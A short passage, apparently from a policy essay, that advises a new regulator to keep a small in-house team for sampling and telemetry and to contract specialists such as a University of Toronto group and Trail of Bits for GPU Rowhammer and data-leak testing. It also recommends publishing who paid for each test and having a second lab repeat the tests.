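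A new regulator would do better to hire a small team to draw samples, run the test accounts and read the telemetry, and to pay others for the specialised work. The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor could already run a Rowhammer test, and firms such as Trail of Bits have tested GPUs for data leaks. Many of these specialists also work for chip makers or cloud providers, or would like to, so the regulator should publish who paid for each test and let a second laboratory repeat any test that clears a card for sharing.
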